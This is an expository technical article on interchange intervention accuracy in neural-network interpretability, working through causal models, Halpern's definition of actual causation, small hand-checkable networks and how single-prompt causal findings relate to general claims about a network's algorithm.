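# Interchange intervention accuracy as evidence for general claims about the algorithm a neural network uses

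## The claim, the intervention and the score

Interpretability researchers use interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) to measure how well a proposed algorithm describes what happens inside a neural network. A researcher writes down an algorithm that might explain the network's behaviour and picks the part of the network that might carry each intermediate result. The researcher then copies that part's state from the run on one input into the run on another. IIA is the share of these swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. Geiger, Wu and colleagues proposed the measure in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2022), and *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) still describes it as the typical way to evaluate how well an algorithm matches a network.

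Researchers usually run the test to assess a general claim, for example that the network computes whether the subject of a sentence is plural and uses the result to choose the verb form. Such a claim covers inputs that nobody has tried. The evidence comes from separate experiments, each on one pair of inputs, and it is far from obvious how much of the general claim a high success rate supports.

Correct behaviour gives very little support to a claim about the algorithm a network uses. In an introduction to the method, the Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a network that adds three numbers without error. The network might add the first two numbers and then the third, start with the last two, or combine all three in some way that no programmer would write, and its outputs would be the same.

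### Causal models

Researchers compare a network with an algorithm by writing both as causal models. A causal model consists of variables, each with a set of possible values, and a mechanism for each variable, a function that determines its value from the values of other variables. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. The gas level equals the knob setting if the gas is connected, the flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter, and the meat cooks according to the flame. If the gas is connected, the knob is at 3, someone presses the igniter and the meat is on, then the flame is 3 and the meat is well done.

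An intervention overrides one mechanism and leaves the others unchanged. For example, someone could pour kerosene into the grill and light it, so that the flame burns low regardless of the knob and igniter. In the model, this means replacing the equation for the flame with "flame = 1". The meat comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3 because the change affects only what is downstream of the flame. The model is causal because it makes predictions like these, which a table of correlations between flames and steaks would not provide.

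A trained network fits the definition exactly. Its variables are its activations, the values its units take during a run, and each unit's mechanism is typically a weighted sum of earlier units followed by a fixed function. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, calls networks complete causal graphs because they fully account for how any valid input becomes an output. Anyone who has the weights can also set any activation to any value and rerun the rest of the network, which experimenters cannot do with brains.

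An algorithm can also be treated as a causal model, with its intermediate results as the variables and its steps as the mechanisms. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that anyone who explains a system by a computation is committed, at least tacitly, to some causal reading of that computation. For a Turing machine, for instance, the variables can be the cells of the tape, and an intervention holds a cell at a chosen symbol.

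The network is the low-level model, and the algorithm is the high-level model. The weights contain all the low-level causal facts, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction*, but people cannot read them. The open question is whether a model with a handful of named variables faithfully summarizes one with millions.

### Claims about one run and claims about many

Causal claims come in several kinds, and a swap can provide evidence about one kind without settling another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) distinguishes claims about particular cases (tokens) from claims about general kinds (types). It also distinguishes relations between events, which it calls causation, from relations between variables, which it calls influence. The entry has no examples from neural networks; those below apply its scheme to a network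 that chooses between "is" and "are".

| | Token | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Causation (events) | The drought caused the famine. *On this prompt, state h caused the answer "is".* | Drowsy driving causes crashes. *States like h cause the answer "is".* |
| Influence (variables) | How much I water this plant affects its height. *On this prompt, the state at this location affects the verb.* | The dose of novocaine affects how much pain patients feel. *Across prompts, the state at this location affects the verb.* |

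In the network examples, the network stays the same throughout, and a token is one run on one prompt. Token causation is also called "singular" or "actual" causation, and type causation is also called "general" or "population-level" causation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001).

"State h caused this answer on this prompt" is a claim of token causation, which researchers commonly test by activation patching. Mueller describes the procedure with the prompt "The manager", whose correct continuation is "is", and the variant "The managers", whose correct continuation is "are". The experimenter runs the variant, records one component's activation, reruns the original prompt with that activation in place, and measures how far the output moves from "is" towards "are". If the output moves, the component's state made a difference on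 that occasion, though formal definitions of an actual cause require more than this.

"The network computes V and uses it to produce the output" is a claim of type influence, because it relates variables that can take many values and covers a whole class of inputs. But it is much stronger than type influence requires. On the philosopher James Woodward's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, X directly influences Y if some possible intervention on X changes Y while interventions hold the other variables in the model fixed. In a model that contains only the inputs, one location and the output, a single swap that changes the verb is enough to show direct influence. "Computes V" also specifies which function of the input the location carries, and "uses it", in the way the algorithm describes, specifies what the output will be for every value that V can take.

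Both additions need evidence. A common way to look for V inside a network is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts V from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether anything downstream depends on it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a network built so that a probe finds information that plays no causal role.

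A token claim can also be true when the corresponding type claim is false, and vice versa. The encyclopedia's entry on the metaphysics of causation gives the example of a golfer whose ball hits a tree and rebounds into the hole. Hitting the tree caused this hole-in-one, but hitting trees does not cause holes-in-one. Conversely, drinking a quart of plutonium causes death, although nobody has ever done it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for language models in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. Suppose a user has tricked a model into answering a harmful request, and an experimenter finds a change of activation that would have produced a refusal. The finding holds for that run, but they write that it does not extend to other inputs without a structural model. A high-level model could serve as that structural model, so it needs its own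 test.

### The interchange intervention

Geiger and colleagues (2021) use as a test case a network that adds three inputs, x, y and z, each between 0 and 9. The proposed algorithm computes an intermediate sum S₁ = x + y, keeps z in a second variable w, and outputs S₁ + w.

The researcher first needs an alignment, which specifies which part of the network carries each variable of the algorithm and which activations stand for which values. Here the hypothesis is that location L₁ in the network carries S₁ and location L₂ carries w. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues formally define an alignment as a partition Π and a family of maps π. The partition gives each variable of the algorithm its own non-empty, non-overlapping set of units and puts the remaining units in a cell that the comparison ignores. The maps translate the activations of each set into a value of the corresponding variable.

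The researcher can derive the maps for intermediate variables by running the network and the algorithm on the same inputs, instead of writing the maps by hand. For example, the activation at L₁ when the network processes (4, 5, 6) maps to 9, because S₁ is 9 when the algorithm processes that input. This method fails if two inputs produce the same activation at L₁ but the algorithm gives them different values of S₁. In that case, the algorithm does not abstract the network under this alignment.

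With the alignment in place, we run the base input, (1, 2, 3), with a state supplied by the source input, (4, 5, 6). We perform this interchange intervention once on each model.

1. On the algorithm, the base gives S₁ = 3 and the source gives S₁ = 9. Run the base with S₁ set to 9. Since w is still 3, the output is 12.
2. On the network, run the source and record the activation at L₁. Then run the base, overwrite L₁ with the recorded activation, let the later units compute as usual, and read the output.
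3. Compare. If the network also outputs 12, the swap is a success.

During the swapped run, L₁ holds 9, although the first two numbers of the base input sum to 3. The experiment checks whether the network then outputs 12, the wrong answer that the algorithm predicts. An output of 6 would mean that the replacement had no effect on the answer, and an output of 15 would suggest that L₁ carries the whole sum.

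A success on this one pair doesn't show that the location carries x + y rather than x + z or y + z. Each source number is 3 greater than its counterpart in the base, so replacing any two of the three addends yields 12. The Stanford AI Lab explains the same task with base (1, 3, 5) and source (4, 5, 6), for which the output would be 14 if the location carried x + y, 13 if it carried x + z and 12 if it carried y + z. Geiger and colleagues accordingly require a match for every ordered pair of inputs. Three digits give 1,000 inputs and so a million pairs, and they require the same for w at L₂. They call the algorithm a constructive abstraction of the network only if all of these match, meaning that interventions on the algorithm's variables always correspond to interventions on the aligned sets of units.

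The swap itself is an existing technique. Mueller notes that "interchange intervention" is another name for patching in an activation from a different input. The method adds the algorithm's prediction of the exact output for each pair of inputs, including pairs for which the output should stay the same.

Copying a state also differs from setting it by hand because it only tests activations that the network produces on some input, not arbitrary values. For this reason, *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) classes agreement under such swaps as a weaker condition than full constructive abstraction. However, when a state from one run is combined with the states of another, the combination may be one that no input could produce.

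### The score

A million pairs is a small number by the standards of a language model, where researchers can only sample, and perfect agreement is rare. IIA turns the all-or-nothing requirement into a proportion. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define it as

$$
\mathrm{IIA}(\mathcal{H},\mathcal{L},(\Pi,\pi)) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{i}\sim\mathbb{P}(\mathrm{Domain}(\omega^{\pi}))}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathbf{X}^{\mathrm{Out}}_{\mathcal{H}}}(\tau^{\pi}(\mathcal{L}_{\mathbf{i}})) = \mathrm{Proj}_{\mathbf{X}^{\mathrm{Out}}_{\mathcal{H}}}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega^{\pi}(\mathbf{i})})\big]\Big]
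$$

The symbols stand for the following:

- $\mathcal{H}$ is the high-level model (the algorithm), $\mathcal{L}$ the low-level model (the network), and $(\Pi,\pi)$ the alignment between them.
- $\mathbf{i}$ is one intervention on the network, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathbf{i}}$ is the network with that intervention in force.
- $\omega^{\pi}$ translates an intervention on the network into the matching intervention on the algorithm. $\mathrm{Domain}(\omega^{\pi})$ is the set of network interventions that have such a translation, and $\mathcal{H}_{\omega^{\pi}(\mathbf{i})}$ is the algorithm with the translated intervention in force.
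- $\tau^{\pi}$ translates the complete state of the network after the run into a complete state of the algorithm.
- $\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathbf{X}^{\mathrm{Out}}_{\mathcal{H}}}$ discards everything except the algorithm's output variables, $\mathbf{X}^{\mathrm{Out}}_{\mathcal{H}}$.
- $\mathbb{1}[\ldots]$ is 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 if it does not.
- $\mathbb{P}$ is a probability distribution over the interventions, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average under that distribution.

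Interchange intervention accuracy is the fraction of sampled swaps for which the two models' outputs agree after the swap is performed on both. It does not measure whether the models' other variables also agree after the swap.

The researcher chooses $\mathbb{P}$ in the formula. The 2022 paper gives every ordered pair of inputs equal weight and treats one variable at a time, sampling pairs at random when there are too many. The general definition also allows swaps that use several sources at once. In one worked example, a task with 81 possible inputs and two intermediate variables, Geiger and colleagues count 6,561 swaps with a single source and 531,441 with two. A uniform distribution over all these swaps would put nearly all its weight on double swaps. Recent papers mostly keep to the simple case. Both *PLOT* (2026) and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) define IIA as the proportion of input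 pairs in an evaluation set on which the network and the algorithm agree, and *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) identifies an intervention with its base and source prompts.

If the base and the source are always the same input, the intervention replaces a state with an identical one and changes nothing. IIA then reduces to ordinary input-output accuracy, as Geiger and colleagues point out. Accuracy here means agreement with the algorithm's answers, which are the right answers if the algorithm solves the task. Anything that IIA adds to a behavioural test therefore has to come from pairs in which the two inputs differ.

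### A network that is always right and scores 81.25%

The 2022 paper contains an example small enough to check by hand. The task is logical conjunction, where the output is True if both inputs are True and False otherwise. The algorithm copies the first input into a variable V₁ and the second into V₂, then outputs "V₁ and V₂".

The network has two hidden units. With True coded as 1 and False as 0, the first unit computes H₁ = 0.45·X₁ + 0.05·X₂ and the second computes H₂ = 0.05·X₁ + 0.5·X₂. The network outputs True if H₁ + H₂ − 1 is greater than zero. The alignment pairs H₁ with V₁ and H₂ with V₂.

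| Input | H₁ | H₂ | H₁ + H₂ − 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (True, True) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | True |
| (True, False) | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | False |
| (False, True) | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | False |
| (False, False) | 0 | 0 | −1 | False |

The network is right on all four inputs, and these are all the inputs there are. No behavioural test could find fault with it.

Four inputs make 16 ordered pairs of base and source, and with two variables to swap there are 32 interchange interventions. Geiger and colleagues report that six of them go wrong, which leaves 26 of 32, or 81.25%. Working through the weights shows which six:

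| Swapped | Base | Source | H₁ | H₂ | H₁ + H₂ − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V₁ | (False, True) | (True, True) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| V₁ | (True, True) | (True, False) | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 |
| V₁ | (False, True) | (True, False) | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| V₂ | (True, True) | (False, True) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| V₂ | (True, False) | (True, True) | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 |
| V₂ | (True, False) | (False, True) | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.05 |

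In every row the algorithm outputs True and the network outputs False. In the third row, the source supplies "first input True" and the base supplies "second input True", which is enough for the algorithm to output True. The network outputs False because H₁ also depends on the second input. H₁ is 0.45 when only the first input is True and 0.50 when both are, and the network exceeds its threshold on (True, True) only because of these small contributions from the other input. The swap removes them and leaves the hidden units at 0.45 and 0.50, a combination that none of the four inputs produces.

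In four of the six failures the output is exactly zero, so they depend on the convention that zero counts as False. If zero counted as True, the network would behave the same on its four inputs but score 30 of 32, or 93.75%. All six failures come from the 24 swaps between different inputs. The other eight swaps pair an input with itself, which only repeats the ordinary accuracy test.

Geiger and colleagues then apply one step of their interchange intervention training, which adjusts a network's weights so that swapped runs give the algorithm's outputs. The two large input weights rise from 0.45 and 0.5 to about 0.50 and 0.55, with small changes to the bias and the output weights. The new network gives the same answer as the old one on every input, and its IIA is 100%. So a given algorithm, under a given alignment, can describe the internal causal structure of one network but not that of another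 that behaves identically on every possible input.

The 81.25% figure also depends on the counting rule. *Bucketing the Good Apples* counts a pair of inputs as a success only if the swap matches for every variable of the algorithm. The six failures above are on six different ordered pairs, so under that rule 10 of 16 pairs pass and the original network scores 62.5%.

The score also depends on the alignment. In the original network, H₁ and H₂ are two different mixtures of the two inputs, and an invertible linear recoding of the hidden layer undoes the mixing and recovers X₁ and X₂ exactly. Swapping one of the recovered coordinates is equivalent to running the network on an ordinary input, where it is always right. Under that alignment, the original network scores 100% for the same algorithm with its weights unchanged. Researchers often learn such recodings from data.

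## From single-prompt causes to a score over many pairs

Each swap that goes into an interchange score is an experiment on one prompt, and it can support a claim about what caused the network's answer to that prompt. But a swap can count as a success without revealing a cause, so a high score may not support such a claim for every prompt. A network can also have a clear cause for its answer on every prompt and still score close to chance. Showing this requires an exact definition of what counts as a cause on a single prompt.

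### Actual causes in a single run

Under the but-for test that lawyers use, a faulty brake caused an accident if the accident would not have happened but for the fault. The test fails when a backup cause would have produced the same outcome. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Suzy's throw caused the breakage, even though Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if she hadn't thrown. Philosophers call this preemption.

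In 2001, the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition meant to handle such cases, and they revised it in 2005. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), Halpern replaced its central condition with a simpler one. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) applies this modified definition to individual predictions of neural networks.

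The definition is relative to a causal model $M$ and a context $\vec u$, which supplies everything that the model takes as given. Here $M$ is the network and $\vec u$ is the prompt. Variables $\vec X$ with values $\vec x$ are an actual cause of an outcome $\varphi$ if three conditions hold:

- **AC1:** On this prompt, the outcome occurs and the variables have these values. In symbols, $(M,\vec u)\models\varphi$ and $(M,\vec u)\models\vec X=\vec x$.
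- **AC2:** There are alternative values $\vec x'$ and a set of other variables $\vec W$, with values $\vec w$ on this prompt, for which $(M,\vec u)\models[\vec W\leftarrow\vec w,\ \vec X\leftarrow\vec x']\,\neg\varphi$. If we change $\vec X$ to $\vec x'$ and hold $\vec W$ at the values it actually has, the outcome no longer occurs.
- **AC3:** $\vec X$ is minimal. No smaller subset of these variables satisfies AC1 and AC2.

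The symbol $\models$ means "the statement on the right is true in this model and context", and the square brackets contain an intervention. Halpern calls $\vec W$, $\vec w$ and $\vec x'$ together a witness. Earlier versions of the definition let the experimenter set $\vec W$ to values other than its actual ones, but the modified version only allows holding $\vec W$ at its actual values.

To apply this to the bottle, we need variables for whether each rock hits. Billy's rock does not hit, because the bottle has already shattered. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because the bottle's shattering does not depend on it, whichever facts we hold fixed. Halpern knows of no convincing argument that any definition of causation is the right one and aims only to show that this one is useful. The subject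 is still unsettled, and *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) proposes another definition, again with preemption as the main test case.

If $\vec W$ is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. Halpern proves that a single variable that passes this test is a cause under all three versions of the definition.

### What one swap establishes

Suppose the base is "The manager" and the source is "The managers". The variable X is the state of one location in the network, treated as a single variable, with value x on the base and x′ on the source. We run the network on the base, replacing x with x′. If the answer changes from "is" to "are", AC2 holds without holding any other variables fixed, and x was an actual cause of "is" on this prompt. This finding covers one base and one alternative value.

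AC3 also matters if we treat the location as several hundred separate units. A few of the units may produce the whole effect, and then the swap shows only that the location contains a cause.

We learn much less if the answer stays the same. AC2 is satisfied if some alternative value and some choice of $\vec W$ would remove the outcome, and the swap has tried only one value, with $\vec W$ empty. Another source might change the answer, or the same source might change it once we stop a backup component from reacting. *Representation in large language models* (2025) warns against reading unchanged behaviour as proof that a component has no role, since the behaviour may be overdetermined, meaning it has several causes that would each suffice alone.

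### What the score adds

A researcher could collect thousands of actual causes by searching each prompt separately, with a different location and source each time. AC2 permits this because it requires only that a suitable alternative exists. In contrast, when a researcher computes IIA, the alignment stays the same for all inputs, the pair distribution determines the sources, and every failure lowers the score.

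The network must also give the particular output that the algorithm predicts. Suppose that in the network that adds three digits, the location L holds the total x + y + z and the later units output it unchanged, but a researcher wrongly aligns L with the intermediate sum S₁ = x + y. The base and source totals differ in 944,748 of the million ordered pairs, so swapping the state at L changes the output 94.5% of the time. The state at L is a but-for cause of the answer on all 1,000 inputs. However, after a swap the network outputs the source's total, while the algorithm predicts the source's x + y plus the base's z. These agree only if the base and the source have the same z, so the IIA is 10%.

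The score also includes pairs where the algorithm predicts no change. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (3, 0, 8), S₁ is 3 on both inputs, so the algorithm predicts that the answer will stay at 6. The network above would output 11, which shows that L carries something besides S₁. Someone looking for actual causes of the base's answer would not choose this source to test whether S₁ makes a difference, because S₁ stays the same. A success on such a pair is weaker evidence than a correctly predicted change, since a location that never affects the output would also pass.

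The score is also an average over a stated population of pairs, so it depends on how common each kind of pair is. If we draw more pairs from the inputs on which the algorithm fits badly, the score falls, even though what caused the answer on each prompt stays the same.

### A success where the swapped variable is not a cause

Suppose a network exactly implements an algorithm that has two true-or-false variables and outputs y = v₁ OR v₂, and the network stores each variable in its own location. We run the network on a base input where both variables are true, but replace the value at v₁'s location with the value from a source input where v₁ is false. Under the algorithm, y stays true because v₂ is still true. The network's output also stays true, so the swap counts as a success.

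Yet v₁ = true was not an actual cause of y on this base under the modified definition. Changing v₁ alone leaves y true, even if we freeze v₂ at its actual value. Changing both variables makes y false, so the two values satisfy AC2 together but not separately. The cause is the conjunction "v₁ = true and v₂ = true", and Halpern calls v₁ = true part of a cause. Halpern's example is a forest fire where lightning and an arsonist's match would each have been enough.

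The same network gives different verdicts on its other inputs (1 stands for true and 0 for false):

| Base (v₁, v₂) | Output | Output after v₁ is flipped | Is the base's v₁ a cause of its output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | Only part of one |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | No |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | Yes |

All four of these swaps are successes, although v₁ is a full cause on only two of the bases. The general claim that the network computes v₁ OR v₂ is true of every row. The success on (1, 1) supports this claim because the output would have changed if the network computed, for example, AND. To show by experiment that the pair of values is the cause on (1, 1), we would have to replace both states in the same run, which a test of one variable at a time never does.

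Definitions differ on whether v₁ = true is a cause or only part of one, but this doesn't affect the score, because under all of them the output should not change when we replace v₁ alone. The 2001 and 2005 definitions count v₁ = true as a cause in its own right because they allow us to set v₂ to false. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) follows a later suggestion by Halpern and uses "cause" for parts of causes as well.

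Networks raise a further complication, because Halpern shows that what counts as a full cause can change when the model includes more of the mechanism. Suppose we add three variables between the inputs and y. A is true when v₁ alone is true, B when v₂ alone is true, and C when both are, and y is true when any of the three is. On the input (1, 1), A and B are false. If we hold them at false and set v₁ to false, C becomes false and so does y, so v₁ = true is now a full cause.

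A network has far more variables than the algorithm meant to describe it, and some of its hidden units may behave like A, B and C. If they do, v₁'s state is an actual cause in the network, while v₁ = true is only part of a cause in the algorithm, even though the two models agree on every swap. So even when IIA is 100%, we cannot assume that a causal claim about a single prompt that is true of the algorithm is also true of the network.

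### Redundant causes inside networks

Mueller argues that redundancy is a practical problem for interpretability. Suppose either of two neurons can push a later unit B close to its maximum, so activating both raises B only slightly more. A researcher who disables one neuron at a time sees a small effect each time and may conclude that neither contributes. Trained networks contain a good deal of redundancy, and engineers can often remove many of their weights without much loss in performance. Mueller therefore expects experiments on single components to miss causes systematically, and extends this criticism to methods that search for alignments.

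What redundancy does to an interchange score depends on the alignment. Take a network that stores a true-or-false variable v in two places and outputs true if either copy is true. The proposed algorithm is simply y = v. If we align v with the first copy alone, there are four combinations of base and source values:

| Base v | Source v | Predicted output | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
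| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the four combinations are equally common, the IIA is 75%. It rises to 100% if we align v with both copies and replace them together. An experimenter who disables the first copy on a base with v = 1 sees no effect and may stop investigating it. The interchange test counts the same lack of effect as a failed prediction, so the redundancy lowers the score, though the score alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

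The direction of the failure is evidence about its cause. Mueller recommends both removing a component's activity where it is present and adding it where it is absent. Testing every ordered pair does both. In this example, adding works but removing doesn't, as we would expect if a second copy can produce the output on its own.

Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components promote the same output, their effects usually add up, so each one remains detectable. But preemption was already known from the 2019 language model GPT-2, in which some attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) take over when an experimenter disables others.

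Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) use these backup heads as their main example in *Slaying the Hydra*, and respond to the problem with Halpern's witnesses. The model has to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom sat down to eat, and Tom passed the salt to", where the right answer is "Anna". They measure how far the model prefers the right name to the wrong one, and how much of that preference disappears when they replace the states of a group of heads with those from another prompt. Replacing the primary group reduces the preference by 0.14 and replacing the backups reduces it by 0.74, so the backups appear more important. They then hold downstream components at their original values so that these cannot compensate, just as we held Billy's miss fixed. The primary group now scores 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

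In the first pair of numbers, experiments on single components in GPT-2 rank the backup cause first. Mueller expected a milder failure, in which such experiments find the primary cause and miss the backup.

Researchers rarely know in advance which components to hold fixed, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues average over many randomly drawn sets of them, which makes missing a cause less likely. Their method ranks components by how much the behaviour depends on them. It does not test which variable a component carries or what the output should be for each value of that variable, because those tests require a proposed algorithm.

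### A cause on every prompt and no common location

Conversely, singular causes can be plentiful when the general claim is false. Suppose a task has n sentence templates, and each prompt has a yes-or-no property v that determines the answer. On a prompt from template k, the network stores v at site k, leaves the other sites at 0 (which stands for "no"), and later reads only site k. On every prompt, one site's state is a but-for cause of the answer.

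Suppose a researcher aligns v with site 1 and draws bases and sources at random, with all templates and both values of v equally common. If both inputs come from template 1, which happens in 1/n² of the pairs, the swap always succeeds. In all other pairs the network either ignores site 1 or reads a 0 that has nothing to do with the source, so it matches the prediction half the time. The expected score is

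$$
\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{n^2}+\frac12\left(1-\frac{1}{n^2}\right)=\frac12+\frac{1}{2n^2}.
$$

With two templates the score is 62.5%, and with ten it is 50.5%, barely better than guessing. Replacing all ten sites at once raises it only to 55%, because the base's template still determines which site the network reads, and the source has usually stored v at a different site.

A difference in encoding has a similar effect. Suppose a network always uses the same site but stores "yes" as 1 on one template and as 0 on another. Swaps within a template always succeed, and swaps between the two always fail. If the templates are equally common, the IIA is 50%, even though the site's state is a but-for cause of the output on every prompt.

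Real language models show signs of the first pattern. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) estimated which parts of five models mattered most for each example in six tasks, with 1,000 examples per task. They then measured what share of each example's top 10% of parts was also in the top 10% for at least half of the other examples. When the parts were attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, the median share was 88.6% or 78.4%, depending on the estimation method. For individual neurons, it was 3.9% or 4.5%.

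The connections that matter also depend on the prompt template. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) studied how GPT-2 small chooses between singular and plural verbs, and found two groups of templates whose important connections hardly overlap. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a set of connections found on one variant of a task accounted for the model's behaviour on another variant in fewer than half of the pairs tested.

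These results do not prove that the models use a different mechanism on each prompt. They rest on estimates of importance, and Li and Subramani's two estimation methods often select different components. Of all the heads and blocks that either method selects for the same task, only 23% are selected by both. The low figure for neurons is also compatible with a shared code, because a variable may correspond to a pattern spread over thousands of neurons, with different ones ranking highest on different prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) objects that an earlier comparison of templates never tested whether the different circuits were functionally equivalent. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that a core set of the features involved in representing a concept recurs across prompts, while more peripheral features vary.

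Swapping activations between templates tests whether the templates share an algorithm more directly than comparing lists of components does. If an activation copied from one template has the predicted effect in another, the two share a location and a code for that variable, even if their circuits look different. If it does not, a researcher can drop the claim that a single algorithm covers both. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) describe a network as being in different computational states on different inputs, and match each state with its own simple algorithm. On a version of GPT-2 small trained on two toy tasks, they found that the algorithms reached lower IIA when they covered more inputs.

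### Whether singular and general claims constrain each other

Philosophers have similarly debated how singular causal claims, such as "David's smoking caused his lung cancer", relate to general ones, such as "smoking causes lung cancer". Hausman (1998), in *Causal Generalizations and Agency*, holds that general causal claims are generalizations about singular ones. The opposite view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces from David Hume to Donald Davidson, is that a singular causal relation holds because a broader regularity or law covers it. Ellery Eells argued in 1991 that the two kinds of claim are almost independent, and that we can infer "very little (if anything)" about either from the other.

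In *The Mishap at Reichenbach Fall*, Hitchcock (1995) replies to Eells with a story from the statistician I. J. Good. Moriarty is about to push a boulder onto Sherlock Holmes, with a 90% chance of killing him. Watson cannot see where Holmes is, but he gets to the boulder first and pushes it in a random direction, which cuts the chance to 10%. The boulder kills Holmes anyway. The singular claim that Watson's push caused the death seems true, and so does the general claim that pushes of this kind prevent deaths. If both are true, an event can apparently cause an outcome that events of its kind prevent.

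Hitchcock argues that the two claims use different contrasts. Watson's push raised the chance of death compared with nobody pushing the boulder, but lowered it compared with Moriarty pushing it. Both comparisons hold for this particular push and for pushes of the same kind, so the apparent conflict does not come from the difference between singular and general claims.

Hausman's view allows the claim that v₁ influences y in the OR network, since generalizations of this sort tolerate exceptions. But an algorithm also predicts what happens on the exceptions, where v₁ is not a full cause, and a generalization about causes leaves that out. We also have to specify which generalization we mean. In the network with a different site for each template, every prompt has some site whose state caused the answer, but the site varies between templates. A high IIA would support the kind of claim that is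 false of this network, that a single site's state caused the answer on every prompt.

The view that laws come first fits the OR case, because we can work out every verdict in the earlier table from the equation y = v₁ OR v₂ and an input. But those verdicts hold for the algorithm, and the example with A, B and C shows that different verdicts may hold for the network. In the network with many sites, the law would have to refer to the template.

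Eells is right about both cases if the general claim is only that v₁ influences y. That claim leaves open whether v₁ was a cause on (1, 1), and finding a cause on every prompt doesn't imply that the causes share a site. But Eells was writing about claims that a factor raises the probability of an effect. The full equation for y contains much more information, and it does settle what caused y in a particular case within the algorithm.

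Hitchcock's point about contrasts applies to every swap, because the source supplies the alternative. Like the claim about Watson, "this state caused the answer" is incomplete until we add "rather than the state from the source." Contrasts do not explain the OR case, where the alternative to v₁ = true is always v₁ = false and the verdict changes because v₂ changes. Hitchcock has a separate condition for such differences in background.

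### When single-prompt findings add up

Hitchcock argues that facts about individuals support a general claim only if they meet a uniformity condition. The condition requires that if David and Mary smoke the same amount and are alike in everything else that affects lung cancer, they have the same chance of getting it. If their chances differ wildly, smoking may still have caused David's cancer, but there is no general fact about how smoking affects cancer.

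The condition has a natural counterpart for swaps. Write $N(b,s)$ for the network's output when base $b$ receives the aligned state from source $s$. Let $V(s)$ be the value that the algorithm gives the swapped variable on the source, and $R(b)$ the values of its remaining variables on the base. The single-prompt findings add up to a general claim if there is one function $g$ such that

$$
N(b,s)=g\big(V(s),R(b)\big)
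$$

for every pair in the class. Two sources with the same $V$ must then have the same effect, and two bases with the same $R$ must respond alike. For the proposed algorithm to be correct about the outputs, $g$ must also be the function that the algorithm computes.

In the adding task, V is the sum of the first two digits, with 19 possible values, and R is the third digit, with 10. A table of 190 entries would therefore summarize a million swaps. The entry for V = 9 and R = 3, where the output should be 12, covers 100 sources and 100 bases, or 10,000 pairs. A success on one of these pairs is evidence for the whole entry only if the other pairs tend to behave the same way. We can check this by choosing sources that share only their value of V, such as (0, 9, 4) and (5, 4, 1).

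The OR network meets the condition. Its bases (1, 1) and (1, 0) respond differently to the same swap, but they differ in v₂, which the algorithm includes. The network with a separate site for each template violates the condition, because two sources with the same v can have different effects depending on the template, which the algorithm does not include. If we restrict both inputs to one template and choose the site to match, the condition holds, and we get n narrow general claims instead of one broad one.

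Successful swaps therefore support the general claim to the extent that the pairs differ in ways the algorithm treats as irrelevant, such as the wording, the template or the digits that make up a given sum. A thousand successes within one template would be just as likely if the network used another site, or the reverse code, in every other template.

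## Which pairs are tested, and what a useless site scores

An interchange score depends on which pairs the researcher draws, so it has no definite meaning until the researcher states them. The pairs also determine the score of a location that has no effect on the network's output, and in one published test such a location scores 100%.

### The choice of pairs

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* breaks a score down by the kind of pair. A language model answers questions with four labelled options by giving the label of the correct one. The hypothesis is that a small subspace of the model's activations (a few directions out of thousands) carries the position of the correct option, from first to fourth. After a swap, the model should give the label that the base question has at the position of the source question's correct option.

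The experiment compares three subspaces. The first is trained on the model's own probabilities for the four labels, and the second on its top answer alone. The third comes from distributed alignment search (DAS), an established method that learns an alignment by gradient descent.

| What differs between base and source | Should the answer change? | Trained on probabilities | Trained on top answer | DAS |
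|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position only (50 pairs) | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Labels only (35 pairs) | No | 91.4% | 81.0% | 89.5% |
| Both (37 pairs) | Yes | 79.3% | 84.7% | 85.6% |
| Average of the three rows | | 90.2% | 88.6% | 91.7% |

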